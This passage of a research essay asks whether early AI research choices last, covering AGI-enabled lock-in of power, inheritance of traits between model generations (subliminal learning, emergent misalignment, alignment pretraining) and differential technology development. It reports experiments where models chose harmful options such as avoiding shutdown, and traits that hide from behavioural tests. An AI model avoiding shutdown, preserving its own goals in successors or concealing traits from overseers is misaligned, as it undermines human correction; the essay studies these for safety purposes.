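The rates of the different events that can end an effect add up. Suppose developers would abandon a new safety method at a rate of 3 percent a year, and someone else would have invented it at a rate of 20 percent a year. The total is 23 percent, so the half-life of the inventor's effect is about three years. Even if developers kept using the method forever, the half-life would rise only to about three and a half years, because someone else would still have invented it at the same rate.

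How low the rate needs to be depends on what the action is for. Tarsney compares spending $1 million on preventing human extinction with spending it on public health. He starts counting 1,000 years from now and deliberately chooses assumptions unfavorable to preventing extinction. If people eventually settle other star systems, preventing extinction is better as long as the rate is below about 0.0135 percent a year, a half-life of roughly 5,100 years. If they never leave the solar system, the half-life has to be at least about 58 million years. But under more optimistic assumptions about what the money achieves and how much value the future holds, a rate of 0.6 percent a year is low enough even if people never leave the solar system.

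Someone who mainly wants AI to stay under human control for the next 30 years can accept much faster fading. An effect with a 2 percent chance of ending each year has a 55 percent chance of lasting 30 years.

Tarsney assumes a constant rate partly for simplicity and partly to avoid favouring longtermism, since a rate that fell over time would make effects last longer. He notes that being uncertain about the rate has similar results to letting it change over time. If the rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.01 percent, the chance that the effect survives for 1,000 years is about 45 percent, nearly all of it from the lower rate. Using the average of the two rates would give only 0.6 percent. So a fairly small chance that very durable effects are possible can account for most of an action's expected influence on the distant future.

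### How advanced AI could make effects last

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any intellectual work that people can, could make institutions and values extremely durable. They define lock-in as happening when the long-run outcome for some feature of the world goes from notably uncertain to much less uncertain. The feature can still change afterward. For example, one country's victory might settle which values shape the future even if that country's government later changed a great deal.

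In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that rulers have failed to control the future because they die, can't choose their successors' values and can't build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. Rebellions, foreign enemies and new inventions also upset their plans. He thinks advanced AI could weaken all of these obstacles.

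Suppose one government dominates the world and wants to make its constitution permanent. It could train an AGI to enforce the constitution and give it control of the police and the army. It would store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves, in several places. As the working systems learned and changed, the government could load the original AGI to check that their goals had stayed the same. MacAskill compares this to asking the framers of the US Constitution what they meant. Two countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way if each could verify that the other's military AI obeyed it.

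Exact copying could also preserve the values of individuals. A digital mind need not age, and the designers of new minds could choose what those minds want. A dictator whose subjects were all designed never to want to rebel wouldn't need to watch them. MacAskill worries that ageless or designed minds might end moral progress even in a free society, if progress depends partly on new generations forming their own views.

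On territory, he suggests that star systems might always be much easier to defend than to conquer, in which case their first owners could keep them indefinitely. He admits that castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers found ways around them. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes how a temporary lead could become permanent without fighting. A country or company that claimed the solar system's unowned resources might get a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun, and outgrow its rivals.

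None of this has to be ready at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can probably hold power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40, with each period twice as long as the last. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each period carries a 10 percent risk of losing power, the leaders have a 35 percent chance of getting through ten periods, which would take more than 10,000 years. With a constant risk, they would still lose power eventually. But if the risk starts at 10 percent and halves each period, they have about an 81 percent chance of never losing it.

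An intelligence explosion would probably make the effects of early choices less durable at first, and more durable later. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes a scenario in which a century of technological progress happens in a decade. People's thinking and institutions would not speed up as much, so it would be as if everyone lived through an ordinary century but was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would face many decisions that are hard to reverse, and would have little time to correct mistakes. MacAskill and Moorhouse think some measures, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only before the explosion.

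Suppose cancelling events keep pace with technology, with a 1 percent chance of one for each year's worth of ordinary progress. An early effect then has a 37 percent chance of surviving a decade that contains a century's worth of progress, the same as its chance of surviving an ordinary century. If the rate afterwards falls to 0.001 percent a year, the chance that the effect survives both the decade and the next thousand years is still about 36 percent. In this case, the effect of an early choice has to last only until lock-in, which might be only a decade or two away, rather than for a thousand years without help.

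### Objections to lock-in

The constitution works only if its makers can give an AGI exactly the goals they intend. If they make a subtle mistake, perfect copying will preserve it. Even if the copy is accurate, after 500 years the original AGI might not understand the questions that the working systems face. Letting it learn could help, but might also change how it interprets the constitution. MacAskill's check is therefore better at catching changes in an AI system's goals than at deciding what those goals require in a changed world.

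The mechanisms also depend on one another. A country with a perfectly stable constitution could still lose a war. Suppose that changes of leadership end a government's influence at a rate of 1 percent a year, and that conquest and disruptive inventions each add another 0.5 percent. If digital minds remove the first risk, the half-life of the government's influence rises only from 35 to 69 years. For an effect to last thousands of years, all three risks have to fall to nearly zero.

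MacAskill gives reasons why disruptions might become less common, such as running out of major inventions to make. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably for a while but always comes to rest. Friction stops the ball, though, and it isn't clear that history has anything similar. Tarsney points out that people a hundred years ago could hardly have imagined today's worst dangers. Even if every known source of disruption declined, this would be only weak evidence that disruption was declining overall, because new technology might bring new sources.

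The most serious objection to Vinge's view is that lock-in preserves whatever values and powers exist when it happens, and research choices made years earlier might have left no trace in them. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may have had an extremely long-lasting influence, because their liberal values have survived for 250 years. But for that to be true, the country would have to win the race to superintelligence, and the institutions that follow would have to rest on those values. A choice about how to train AI systems in 2026 has to survive for a much shorter time, but it has much less support than a constitution that millions of people grew up with.

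MacAskill expects the variance in how good the future could be, which measures how open it is, to fall by only about a third this century, and he does not claim to be confident that lock-in will happen. His argument is a reason to take very durable effects seriously, but it gives little reason to expect them from a typical research project.

### A test for research choices

MacAskill looks for effects that could easily have failed to occur, will last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and change its expected value in a predictable way. That is stricter than necessary for someone concerned with the next few decades, and whether people can predict if an effect will be good is a separate problem. These questions are enough to judge whether a research choice is likely to last:

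1. How soon would someone else have made the same choice?
2. Does each use of the result make further use more likely?
3. How much capability or money do people give up by keeping it?
4. What would it cost to reverse later, and who would want to?
5. Is it likely to survive until AI systems do most AI research, or until some group makes its power permanent?

A cheaper way to train models usually fails the first question, because many companies are looking for the same savings. A common format for recording what AI agents do might pass the first four. Companies could easily have kept using different formats, each new tool that reads the common format makes it more useful, and keeping it takes little effort. It could still fail the fifth question if later systems worked in ways the format could not describe.

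A value trained into one model might pass all five if later models inherited it, since developers would then preserve it without choosing it again. Researchers can test for inheritance by training one model on another's output and checking what carries over.

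## Do the traits of one AI model carry over to its successors?

An early choice about an AI model's values could last with little further effort if each model passed its values on to the next. Chalmers argues in *The Singularity* that a system that values scientific progress has a reason to build successors that value it too, because they will then produce more of it. Those successors have the same reason when they build their own, so if people give the first system good values, later systems should inherit them.

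The argument has the form of a mathematical induction, in which a first case holds and each case guarantees the next. Chalmers recognised that the steps are much less certain when each one involves building an AI system. In a crisis, a system might need a powerful successor immediately and have no time to get the successor's values right, and even careful work can have unforeseen results. He also considered the Kantian possibility that a sufficiently intelligent successor would reject its predecessor's values as irrational, but he leaned towards Hume's view that intelligence and values are independent.

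A system may also lack the skill to pass on its values. AI companies can make models more capable without being able to control exactly what those models value, and a model that takes over the work may have the same problem. Or people may have misread the first system's values. If training taught it to please its evaluators, and they mistook this for honesty, a perfect copy would preserve the wrong trait. Finally, a laboratory that builds ten candidate successors and keeps the one with the best test scores may choose a model with different values, whatever the earlier system intended.

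If each generation has a 95 percent chance of passing its values on intact, the chance that they survive ten generations is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 percent. Over twenty generations, it falls to about 36 percent. A company that built a new generation every six months would reach the twentieth in ten years. For the values to have a 90 percent chance of surviving all twenty, each step would have to be about 99.5 percent reliable.

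Correcting errors changes this. If a generation that has lost the values has a 20 percent chance of being followed by one that regains them, the chance that a later generation has them settles at 80 percent, however long the chain. But a system with the wrong values has no reason to restore the right ones and, by Chalmers's own argument, has a reason to pass on its own. The correction therefore has to come from outside the chain, for example from people who compare every new model with the same written standard.

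### Four channels

An earlier model can influence a later one in at least four ways. Its writing may end up in the later model's training data. Developers may train the later model to imitate the earlier one's outputs, a method called distillation. The earlier model may score the later one's answers, so that training favours the answers it rates highly. It may also do some of the research used to build the later model, such as choosing the data or designing the training method.

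Chalmers's argument and Ord's warning that one system with the wrong aims could corrupt all the later ones both concern the last of these, in which a system deliberately builds its successor. The experiments so far mostly concern the other three, in which people run the training and a trait may pass on without anyone intending it. One test question in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. In its scenario, a model is designing its successor and must choose whether to make it follow the developers' goals or preserve the model's own, but the model only picks an answer and nobody builds the successor.

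### Training text

Tice and colleagues tested whether training a model on text about AI affects how it behaves as an AI assistant. They compared four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One learned from ordinary text, mostly from the web, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus AI-written documents, about 1 percent of the total, that described AI systems behaving badly (for one model) or well (for the other) when the stakes were high.

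The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios. Each offered a safe action and a harmful one that would help an AI system pursue its own goals, such as avoiding shutdown. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios but not the other 1,503. The models chose the harmful action at these rates:

| Training text | Scenarios like those in the documents | Other scenarios |
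|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the harmful action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. So the early difference remained after a large amount of further training.

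The bad documents did not have the same lasting effect when they were included throughout training. After post-training, the model trained this way behaved better than the ordinary model, perhaps because early exposure makes bad behaviour easier to train away. Adding the documents only near the end of training did cause a lasting increase in harmful choices.

Good documents also worked well late in training. When the researchers added them only in the final 1 percent of training, the rate of harmful choices after post-training was 15.2 percent, compared with 13.2 percent when the documents were included throughout. A developer could therefore improve an existing model with little extra training, but a later developer could change the trait just as easily, so an early choice may not last.

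The models with added good documents scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven capability tests. That drop is modest, but companies that accept even a modest drop may fall behind competitors. The scenarios were multiple-choice questions, and the post-training did not include reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which leading companies now use heavily.

AI models wrote the added documents, both good and bad, as instructed. The experiment therefore shows that the content of AI-written text can influence a later model, but not that the values of the model that wrote it do.

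Other work suggests that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, has lasting effects. Tice and colleagues report that Ji and colleagues (2025) found that language models tend to revert to behaviour from pretraining after developers train them to behave differently, and that this tendency seems to grow with model size and the amount of data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues found that carefully filtering the pretraining text can leave a model ignorant of chosen technical subjects. Some models have acted to keep their earlier values during retraining.

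These results concern different stages in the training of one model. They apply to successors when a company builds several assistants on the same pretrained model, as often happens. If the company pretrains a new model from scratch, the missing knowledge will probably return unless the company filters the text again.

### Learning from numbers

A trait can also pass through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output containing anything else and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes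 picks cats.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation, as Tang, Anand and Paulo report in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), depends on both models starting from the same weights. A simplified version goes as follows. Suppose that giving the teacher its trait changes those weights by a small amount $\Delta$. For an input $x$, let $J_x$ be the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J_x\Delta$. If the student takes one small training step, of size $\eta$, to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

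$$\delta = \eta J_x^{\top} J_x \Delta$$

Comparing the direction of this change with the teacher's gives

$$\Delta \cdot \delta = \eta \lVert J_x\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher overall, whatever the input is about, and numbers can work as well as sentences about cats. This doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will pass to the student. The result also doesn't hold if the student starts from different weights, because the two models' outputs then respond differently to the same change.

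Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass traits between models with different origins, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that traits pass only between models that start from the same weights. Tang and colleagues disagree. They counted a student as affected if it gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any student in a control group did. When teacher and student were copies of the same small Pythia model, 97 percent of students met this standard, and the median rise in probability among those students was 35.3 percentage points.

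When the two models had different starting weights and a different order of training data, only 19 percent of students met the standard, with a median rise of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, a family with a different architecture, the figures were 14 percent and 2.5 points. So a shared origin isn't necessary, but the effect was usually much weaker without one.

The method of distillation also matters. Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain much more information than finished text. A preference for bears then passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. In tests that varied starting weights and training data separately, copies of the same model had no consistent advantage. But the teacher's probabilities included those for animal names, and removing these names from the training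 signal sharply reduced the effect, so much of the transfer may have been fairly direct.

Nief and colleagues think subliminal learning is mostly a side effect of LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a model's weights and leaves the rest unchanged. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with a medium-sized addition and disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues passed on a preference while training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. We can't infer from either result how strong the effect would be in a frontier model.

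### What the student picks up

It isn't clear that these students acquire a preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the usual experiments can't distinguish a student that likes owls from one that is just more likely to mention them, because the teacher always likes the animal being tested. The distinction hardly matters for animals, but it matters for honesty, because a model can mention honesty often without being honest.

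The copying is also imprecise. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students often picked up the teacher's trait and also became more likely to give related answers. Nief and colleagues found that students of a wolf-loving teacher often chose wolverines. Similar errors in copying a model's values could be serious. The successor to a model that follows its developers' intentions might follow their literal instructions instead.

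A model may show an inherited trait only in conditions similar to those it was trained in. One of Nief and colleagues' models normally mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers. After it learned from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4 percent of answers when the test used the same standing instruction as the training, but in only 12.9 percent when the researchers removed that instruction.

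A preference for an animal may also be unusually easy to pass on. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces most of the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity. Pushing an untrained model in that direction largely reproduced the trait, and removing the direction from the teacher largely prevented the transfer. Human values conflict and depend on circumstances, so a single direction may not capture them.

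Later training can also damage good values by accident. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on insecure computer code could make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to Nief and colleagues, a follow-up by Turner and colleagues found the effect in models of several families and sizes. In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, training on outdated nineteenth-century bird names led some models to answer as if they were living in that century. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes a way to measure how far misalignment spreads across subjects and tasks in a misaligned model or its student.

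Emergent misalignment is a particular problem for Chalmers's induction, because a system could damage its successor's values while trying to teach it something narrow. Tice and colleagues found that documents about well-behaved AI gave no protection against emergent misalignment.

### Ten or twenty generations

Cloud and colleagues studied only one step from teacher to student. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) repeated that step ten times in a row in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They gave three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model a preference for owls, and each copy started a chain. In every generation, the latest model in the chain wrote lists of numbers, which the researchers used to fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model.

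When asked to choose an animal, the first models mentioned owls every time. The rate fell to 55.6 percent after one step and 21.1 percent after ten, while the untreated model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. After the first step, each generation therefore kept on average about 90 percent of the previous one's rate. If that continued, about 7 percent of answers would mention owls by the twentieth generation.

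These chains had favourable conditions. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three starting models because many of their outputs passed the filter. In another chain, the first model wrote mostly words instead of numbers, so the filter removed nearly all its data and the trait disappeared. In the successful chains, every student also started from the same original model.

The trait could also be present without showing in a model's behaviour. When the researchers removed the usual standing instruction, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity still pointed in the direction associated with owls on every prompt. Someone who tested only their behaviour might have concluded that the trait was gone. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous trait, or to check that a good one has survived, would have to test models in several settings and examine their internal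 activity.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, studied seven traits, including flattery, misalignment and contempt for humanity. They trained a model to show a trait and then repeatedly fine-tuned the original model on the latest version's outputs. The traits mostly faded or stayed the same. With enough data, a mystical way of talking lasted for at least 20 rounds. When the outputs were free-form documents instead of answers to questions, a trait grew substantially stronger in only 12 of 270 trials.

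Small differences at the start sometimes had large effects. A superstitious kind of optimism grew stronger with 24 starting examples and 30 or 40 new ones per round, but almost disappeared by the sixth round with 26 starting examples. Nobody could have used this sensitivity to steer the outcome, because there was no way to predict that two more examples would reverse the result.

Roe and colleagues also tried a method that trains a model to prefer one answer over another. Traits reliably grew stronger when each model started from the previous model's weights, but mostly did not when each started again from the original weights. A company that keeps updating one model may therefore be more likely to amplify its quirks than one that regularly starts afresh. The results are limited evidence about AI-written feedback, because the researchers always marked the newer model's answer as the better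 one, and an AI judge might not favour answers that resemble its own.

A trait also cannot carry over if the successor model stops working. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), models trained on their own output for five generations became much worse at predicting real text. Their perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 2.13 times that of a control model for Pythia-160M and 1.46 times for Gemma-2-2B. In *Break Step* (2026), five of the eight models tested drifted slowly, and the other three became incoherent within three generations. Roe and colleagues often saw a similar problem when they amplified traits; for example, their superstitious optimist ended up writing mostly emojis.

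Developers can avoid most of this damage by keeping older data alongside the new, according to earlier studies described in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026). But in a simple mathematical model of the process, *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) finds that rare words and phrases disappear before common ones. If values behave the same way, the most fragile would be those that rarely come up in ordinary use, such as a willingness to accept being shut down.

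Models that train on each other's outputs also become more alike, according to research described in *A Dominant Supplier*. A difference between two companies' models could fade even if each company faithfully passed its own model's traits on to its successors. The paper's title suggests that a company that wrote most of the shared text would mainly slow the drift and have less influence over its direction.

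### When developers change the method

Vinge's view holds only if values survive changes in how developers build AI, as well as repetitions of one method. Vo et al. and Roe et al. used the same original model throughout each chain, but a real successor may be larger, start from new random weights and learn from different data. In Tang et al.'s experiments with numbers, changing the starting weights and the order of the data weakened the typical successful transfer from 35.3 points to 0.8. One such change could do more to erase a trait than ten generations built by the same method.

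A successor's larger size alone may be less of an obstacle to traits carrying over. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities, their smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one they tried, up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. Transfer from smaller to larger models is the relevant case for successors, which are often larger than the models before them.

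A trait should survive a change of method better if it is passed on through ordinary prose than through a hidden signal in numbers, since any language model can learn from prose. Tang and colleagues cite two studies from 2026, by Draganov and colleagues and by Aden-Ali and colleagues, in which preferences passed between different families of model through filtered prose. Developers could also add documents about well-behaved AI to the training data of every new model. But the trait would then last because people kept adding the documents, not because the models passed it on by themselves.

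Reinforcement learning may be a harder test, because it rewards whatever passes a check and could gradually replace values from earlier training. None of these experiments followed a trait through several generations of reinforcement learning. A better test of Vinge's view would start with a value more complicated than a favourite animal and vary the model's size, data and training method between generations. It would also let the earlier models do some of the research, because Chalmers's argument depends on models influencing their successors that way.

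## Can researchers influence the outcome by choosing what to develop first?

Researchers who can't rely on later models to inherit good values can still try to change the conditions in which those models appear. An intelligence explosion would probably go better if ways to control these models and defences against their misuse came first.

The idea is much older than AI. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes how followers of the philosopher Mo Zi, in China's Warring States era, tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states. They also developed and spread knowledge of how to defend a city, hoping to make wars of aggression impractical.

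### Bostrom's principle

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. Vaccines and disease sensors, for example, should come before new biological weapons. Bostrom thought a ban on any technology with large commercial potential would probably be violated. An imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because a little cheating does little damage. But with microscopic machines that copy themselves in the wild, a single violation could end humanity. Even where a ban would fail, people can still affect how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order.

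In 2002 Bostrom counted superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He argued that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that it could shorten the period between the first dangerous nanotechnology and a defence against it, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he kept the principle but gave more weight to the counterargument that a later arrival would leave more time to work out how to control such a system. The principle alone doesn't settle whether to hurry AI or slow it down, because that depends on which dangers are greater and which safeguards are missing.

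The case against bans is also weaker for today's AI than for nanotechnology. Bostrom made an exception for technologies that need rare materials or large factories, and leading AI models need huge numbers of advanced chips. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, notes that one company, ASML, has a near monopoly on the most advanced chip-printing machines. He thinks rivals might need well over a decade to catch up, and the American government has used the monopoly to restrict sales to China. He compares a partial ban to a house lock, which is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar.

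The plan from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, relies mainly on slowing AI development. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040 to give the world time to prepare.

### A worked example

Suppose building a dangerously capable AI system takes 60 units of research, and working out how to make it safe takes 20. Ten researchers work on capability and two on safety, and each completes one unit a year. The system arrives after six years and the safety methods after ten, so for four years people have a dangerous system they don't know how to make safe.

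Now one person moves from capability to safety. Nine people finish the 60 units of capability work in about 6.7 years, and three people finish the 20 units of safety work in the same time. Capability is delayed by only eight months. Moving one person in twelve makes this much difference because so few worked on safety to begin with. The move raises safety research by half and cuts capability research by a tenth.

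Safety work can also advance capability, an effect known as spillover. If each unit of safety work also yields half a unit of capability, the three safety researchers add 1.5 units of capability a year, and safety is again about a year late.

AI may also speed up one kind of research more than the other. The last three rows of this table assume no spillover, and that AI starts to double researchers' output at the end of year 3:

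| Situation | Capability arrives | Safety arrives | Safety is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten on capability, two on safety | 6.0 years | 10.0 years | 4.0 years late |
| Nine and three | 6.7 years | 6.7 years | on time |
| Nine and three, with spillover | 5.7 years | 6.7 years | 1.0 year late |
| Nine and three, AI speeds only capability | 4.8 years | 6.7 years | 1.8 years late |
| Nine and three, AI speeds only safety | 6.7 years | 4.8 years | 1.8 years early |
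| Nine and three, AI speeds both | 4.8 years | 4.8 years | on time |

A good division of human researchers can become a bad one once AI does part of the work, unless companies also decide how to divide the AI's labour.

Spillover doesn't make the move a mistake. With the original ten and two, the same spillover would have left safety about 4.5 years late. A small amount of extra work would widen that original gap only if it added more than about eight times as much capability as safety. This is because a small rise in the yearly output of safety research brings safety forward about eight times as far as an equal rise in capability research brings capability forward. That standard is easy to meet, but work labelled as safety that does nothing to make the dangerous system safer would fail it.

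The example assumes that all the safety work can happen in advance. If the last five units could start only once the dangerous capability existed, three researchers would then need another 20 months, however early they had finished the rest. Moving all twelve people to safety work at that point would cut the wait to five months. This is one reason why a pause at the right moment might help more than an equally long period of extra preparation.

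### Which technologies protect people?

Nielsen objects that, unlike in the example, it is often unclear in practice which work counts as safety, and that well-informed people confidently give opposite answers. Even a shield against nuclear missiles, which sounds purely defensive, may make a country more tempted to strike first, because it has less to fear from retaliation. Links between brains and computers, which Vinge favoured, might help people keep up with AI or give companies and governments a way to dominate them. Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, while Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default.

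Nielsen also wonders whether people's classifications just follow their current worries. Around 2002, more people publicly feared nanotechnology than AI, so building a superintelligence could look like a protective measure. He adds that AI might help people attack with nanotechnology more than it helps others defend against it, in which case an early superintelligence would make the danger from nanotechnology worse.

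These cases make the principle harder to use, though they don't refute it. A technology's effects depend on who has it, when they get it and what else exists, so a label such as "defensive" is only a first guess. Nielsen accepts that some cases are fairly clear, such as safer aircraft and most vaccines. For the rest, he recommends regular reassessment by independent people with different views, and perhaps prediction markets. This advice is sensible, but it is hardest to follow for choices whose effects lie decades ahead, which are the main choices Bostrom meant the principle to guide.

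There may also be no defence against some dangers. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) discusses "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple procedures that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. The order of discovery often matters, since a new germ is much less dangerous to a population that is already immune. But he also considers recipes that would be extremely difficult to defend against, no matter what people had developed first. He thinks self-replicating machines might be one. If so, the only protection is not to develop the dangerous technology, and the order in which people develop other technologies makes no difference.

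### What researchers have proposed to do

In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) agreed that people were unlikely to halt technological progress voluntarily, and that advanced AI would turn out well only with careful effort. They had different plans for that effort and disagreed about a great deal else, including how to reason.

In their 2012 paper on the routes to an intelligence explosion, Muehlhauser and Salamon recommended solving the scientific, philosophical and technical problems of AI safety faster than the problems of AI capability. They wanted the first superhuman AI to be safe, because there might be no second chance. A researcher who followed their advice would study how to give a system goals that reflect human values, how to keep those goals stable while it changes itself, and how to confine it. Brian Tomasik's *Differential Intellectual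 Progress as a Positive Sum Project* (2013) extends the plan to philosophy and to institutions for cooperation, which could help people with many different values.

The problem with starting so early is that nobody knew in 2012 what advanced AI would look like. Much of the early theory was about systems with explicit goals, whereas today's models get their behaviour from training. In the worked example, some of the 20 units would turn out not to count. The general questions still apply to current models, but researchers have had to find new ways to study them.

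Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, had a more practical plan. They were building OpenCog, an open-source project that aimed at AGI. They doubted that anyone could guarantee a friendly AGI, and wanted only to improve the odds. They didn't expect governments to ban the research, partly because no clear test separates a step towards AGI from a better search engine. They also thought a ban that some countries broke might leave the work to the people least concerned with ethics. Their proposals ask developers to:

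1. Build in the several kinds of memory that ethical judgement draws on, including memory of past cases, habits and stated rules.
2. Teach ethics through practice, feedback and example, at a level that suits the system's stage of development.
3. Give the system a few explicit and stable top goals, from which it works out the others.
4. Keep early self-improvement fairly slow, and make the system want to consult people about changes to itself.
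5. Connect it closely to the internet and to many different people.
6. Build online tools that help people with opposed views arrive at values they can all accept.
7. Create a community of AGIs that can correct any member that goes wrong.
8. Advance the theory of AI ethics together with the software.
9. Develop advanced AGI sooner, not later.

Goertzel and Pitt note that the fourth proposal is almost the opposite of confinement. They thought a system that changed itself in isolation was more likely to develop in an unexpected direction. But someone who fears that the system will manipulate people would see its extensive contact with them as the main danger. Goertzel and Pitt also admit that, under the seventh proposal, if one AGI suddenly became far more capable than the rest, the others could not correct it.

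The ninth proposal seems to contradict the fourth. Goertzel and Pitt argue that the same ideas produce slower progress with weaker computers and poorer programming tools, so an early start gives ethical theory more time to keep up. But early success also attracts money, which brings better computers sooner, as happened with language models after 2022. The argument works best for research too obscure to attract a surge of investment.

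Some of the nine proposals also depended on how OpenCog worked. It stored part of its knowledge in explicit logical form, which would make it easier for one system to inspect another. The neural networks that became dominant store most of what they know in weights that nobody can read directly. A proposal that relies on one design loses most of its effect if developers choose a different one. The second proposal applies more widely, because developers can give feedback to almost any system that learns.

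According to Forethought's paper on preparing for an intelligence explosion, AI is likely to bring tools for coordination and good government as well as new dangers. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), also written for Forethought, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that people shouldn't simply wait for such tools. A researcher could collect past questions and their outcomes to train and test an AI forecaster. Others could build systems that help negotiators find an agreement, or that let one country prove to another that it is keeping a treaty without revealing its secrets. Defensive projects include automating safety research and detecting new diseases early.

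Companies may build useful tools anyway, but Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that even a small speed-up could matter if it brings a tool into use before a critical period. If AI sped up progress tenfold, a tool that came six months earlier would be available for five more years' worth of progress at the ordinary pace. Companies are less likely to build tools that few customers will pay for, such as treaty verification, so researchers have good reason to choose these over another general assistant.

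The objection that these tools could be misused is harder to answer. A program that finds flaws in software helps whoever runs it first, and an AI that helps governments reach agreements could also help companies fix prices. Giving defenders access first would reduce this risk, but only until attackers could build their own version. The tools also wouldn't make an uncontrollable AI controllable, unless they sped up safety research or helped governments agree on a delay.

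### Training from human feedback

The best test of differential development in AI so far is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that researchers developed largely for safety and that became a very successful product. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017. A person looks at two attempts at a task, $A$ and $B$, and picks the better one. A neural network learns to give each attempt a score $r$ that predicts such choices, using the formula

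$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The system then practises to earn high scores. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. They didn't have to define a good backflip in code.

In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used the method to make GPT-3 follow instructions. People preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. On one test, the trained models also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Even for the largest model, the feedback training took less than 2 percent of the computing power OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Later that year OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, whose popularity set off a rush of investment in AI.

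Christiano defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argued that it was the simplest plausible way to make an AI do what people want, and that researchers needed to have it working before they could study harder problems, such as tasks too complicated for people to judge. He thought it had done little to speed up AI, because training on examples of good answers worked nearly as well for the products of the time, and companies would have adopted feedback anyway as it became more valuable. He also warned that holding back a useful method could cause people to underestimate AI, which would make progress more sudden when they found out.

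Several people who replied to the essay thought he was underestimating the effect of ChatGPT, which had drawn in money and competitors. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred models trained with human feedback to models trained only on examples, but that training on examples alone made GPT-3 much better at following instructions. So OpenAI could probably have released a popular chatbot without human feedback, though it might have been less popular.

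Christiano's argument that others would have done the work anyway also weakens his own case. If another team would have developed the method a year later, his team is responsible for only a year of both the extra investment and the safety benefit. The work was then worthwhile mainly if safety researchers used that year to make progress on the harder problems.

Those problems arise because the method trains a system to produce what people approve of. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that people, and the models that predict their choices, sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with the user over a correct one. Christiano himself rejected the idea that any progress with human feedback is progress on alignment.

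### Does better control bring dangerous systems sooner?

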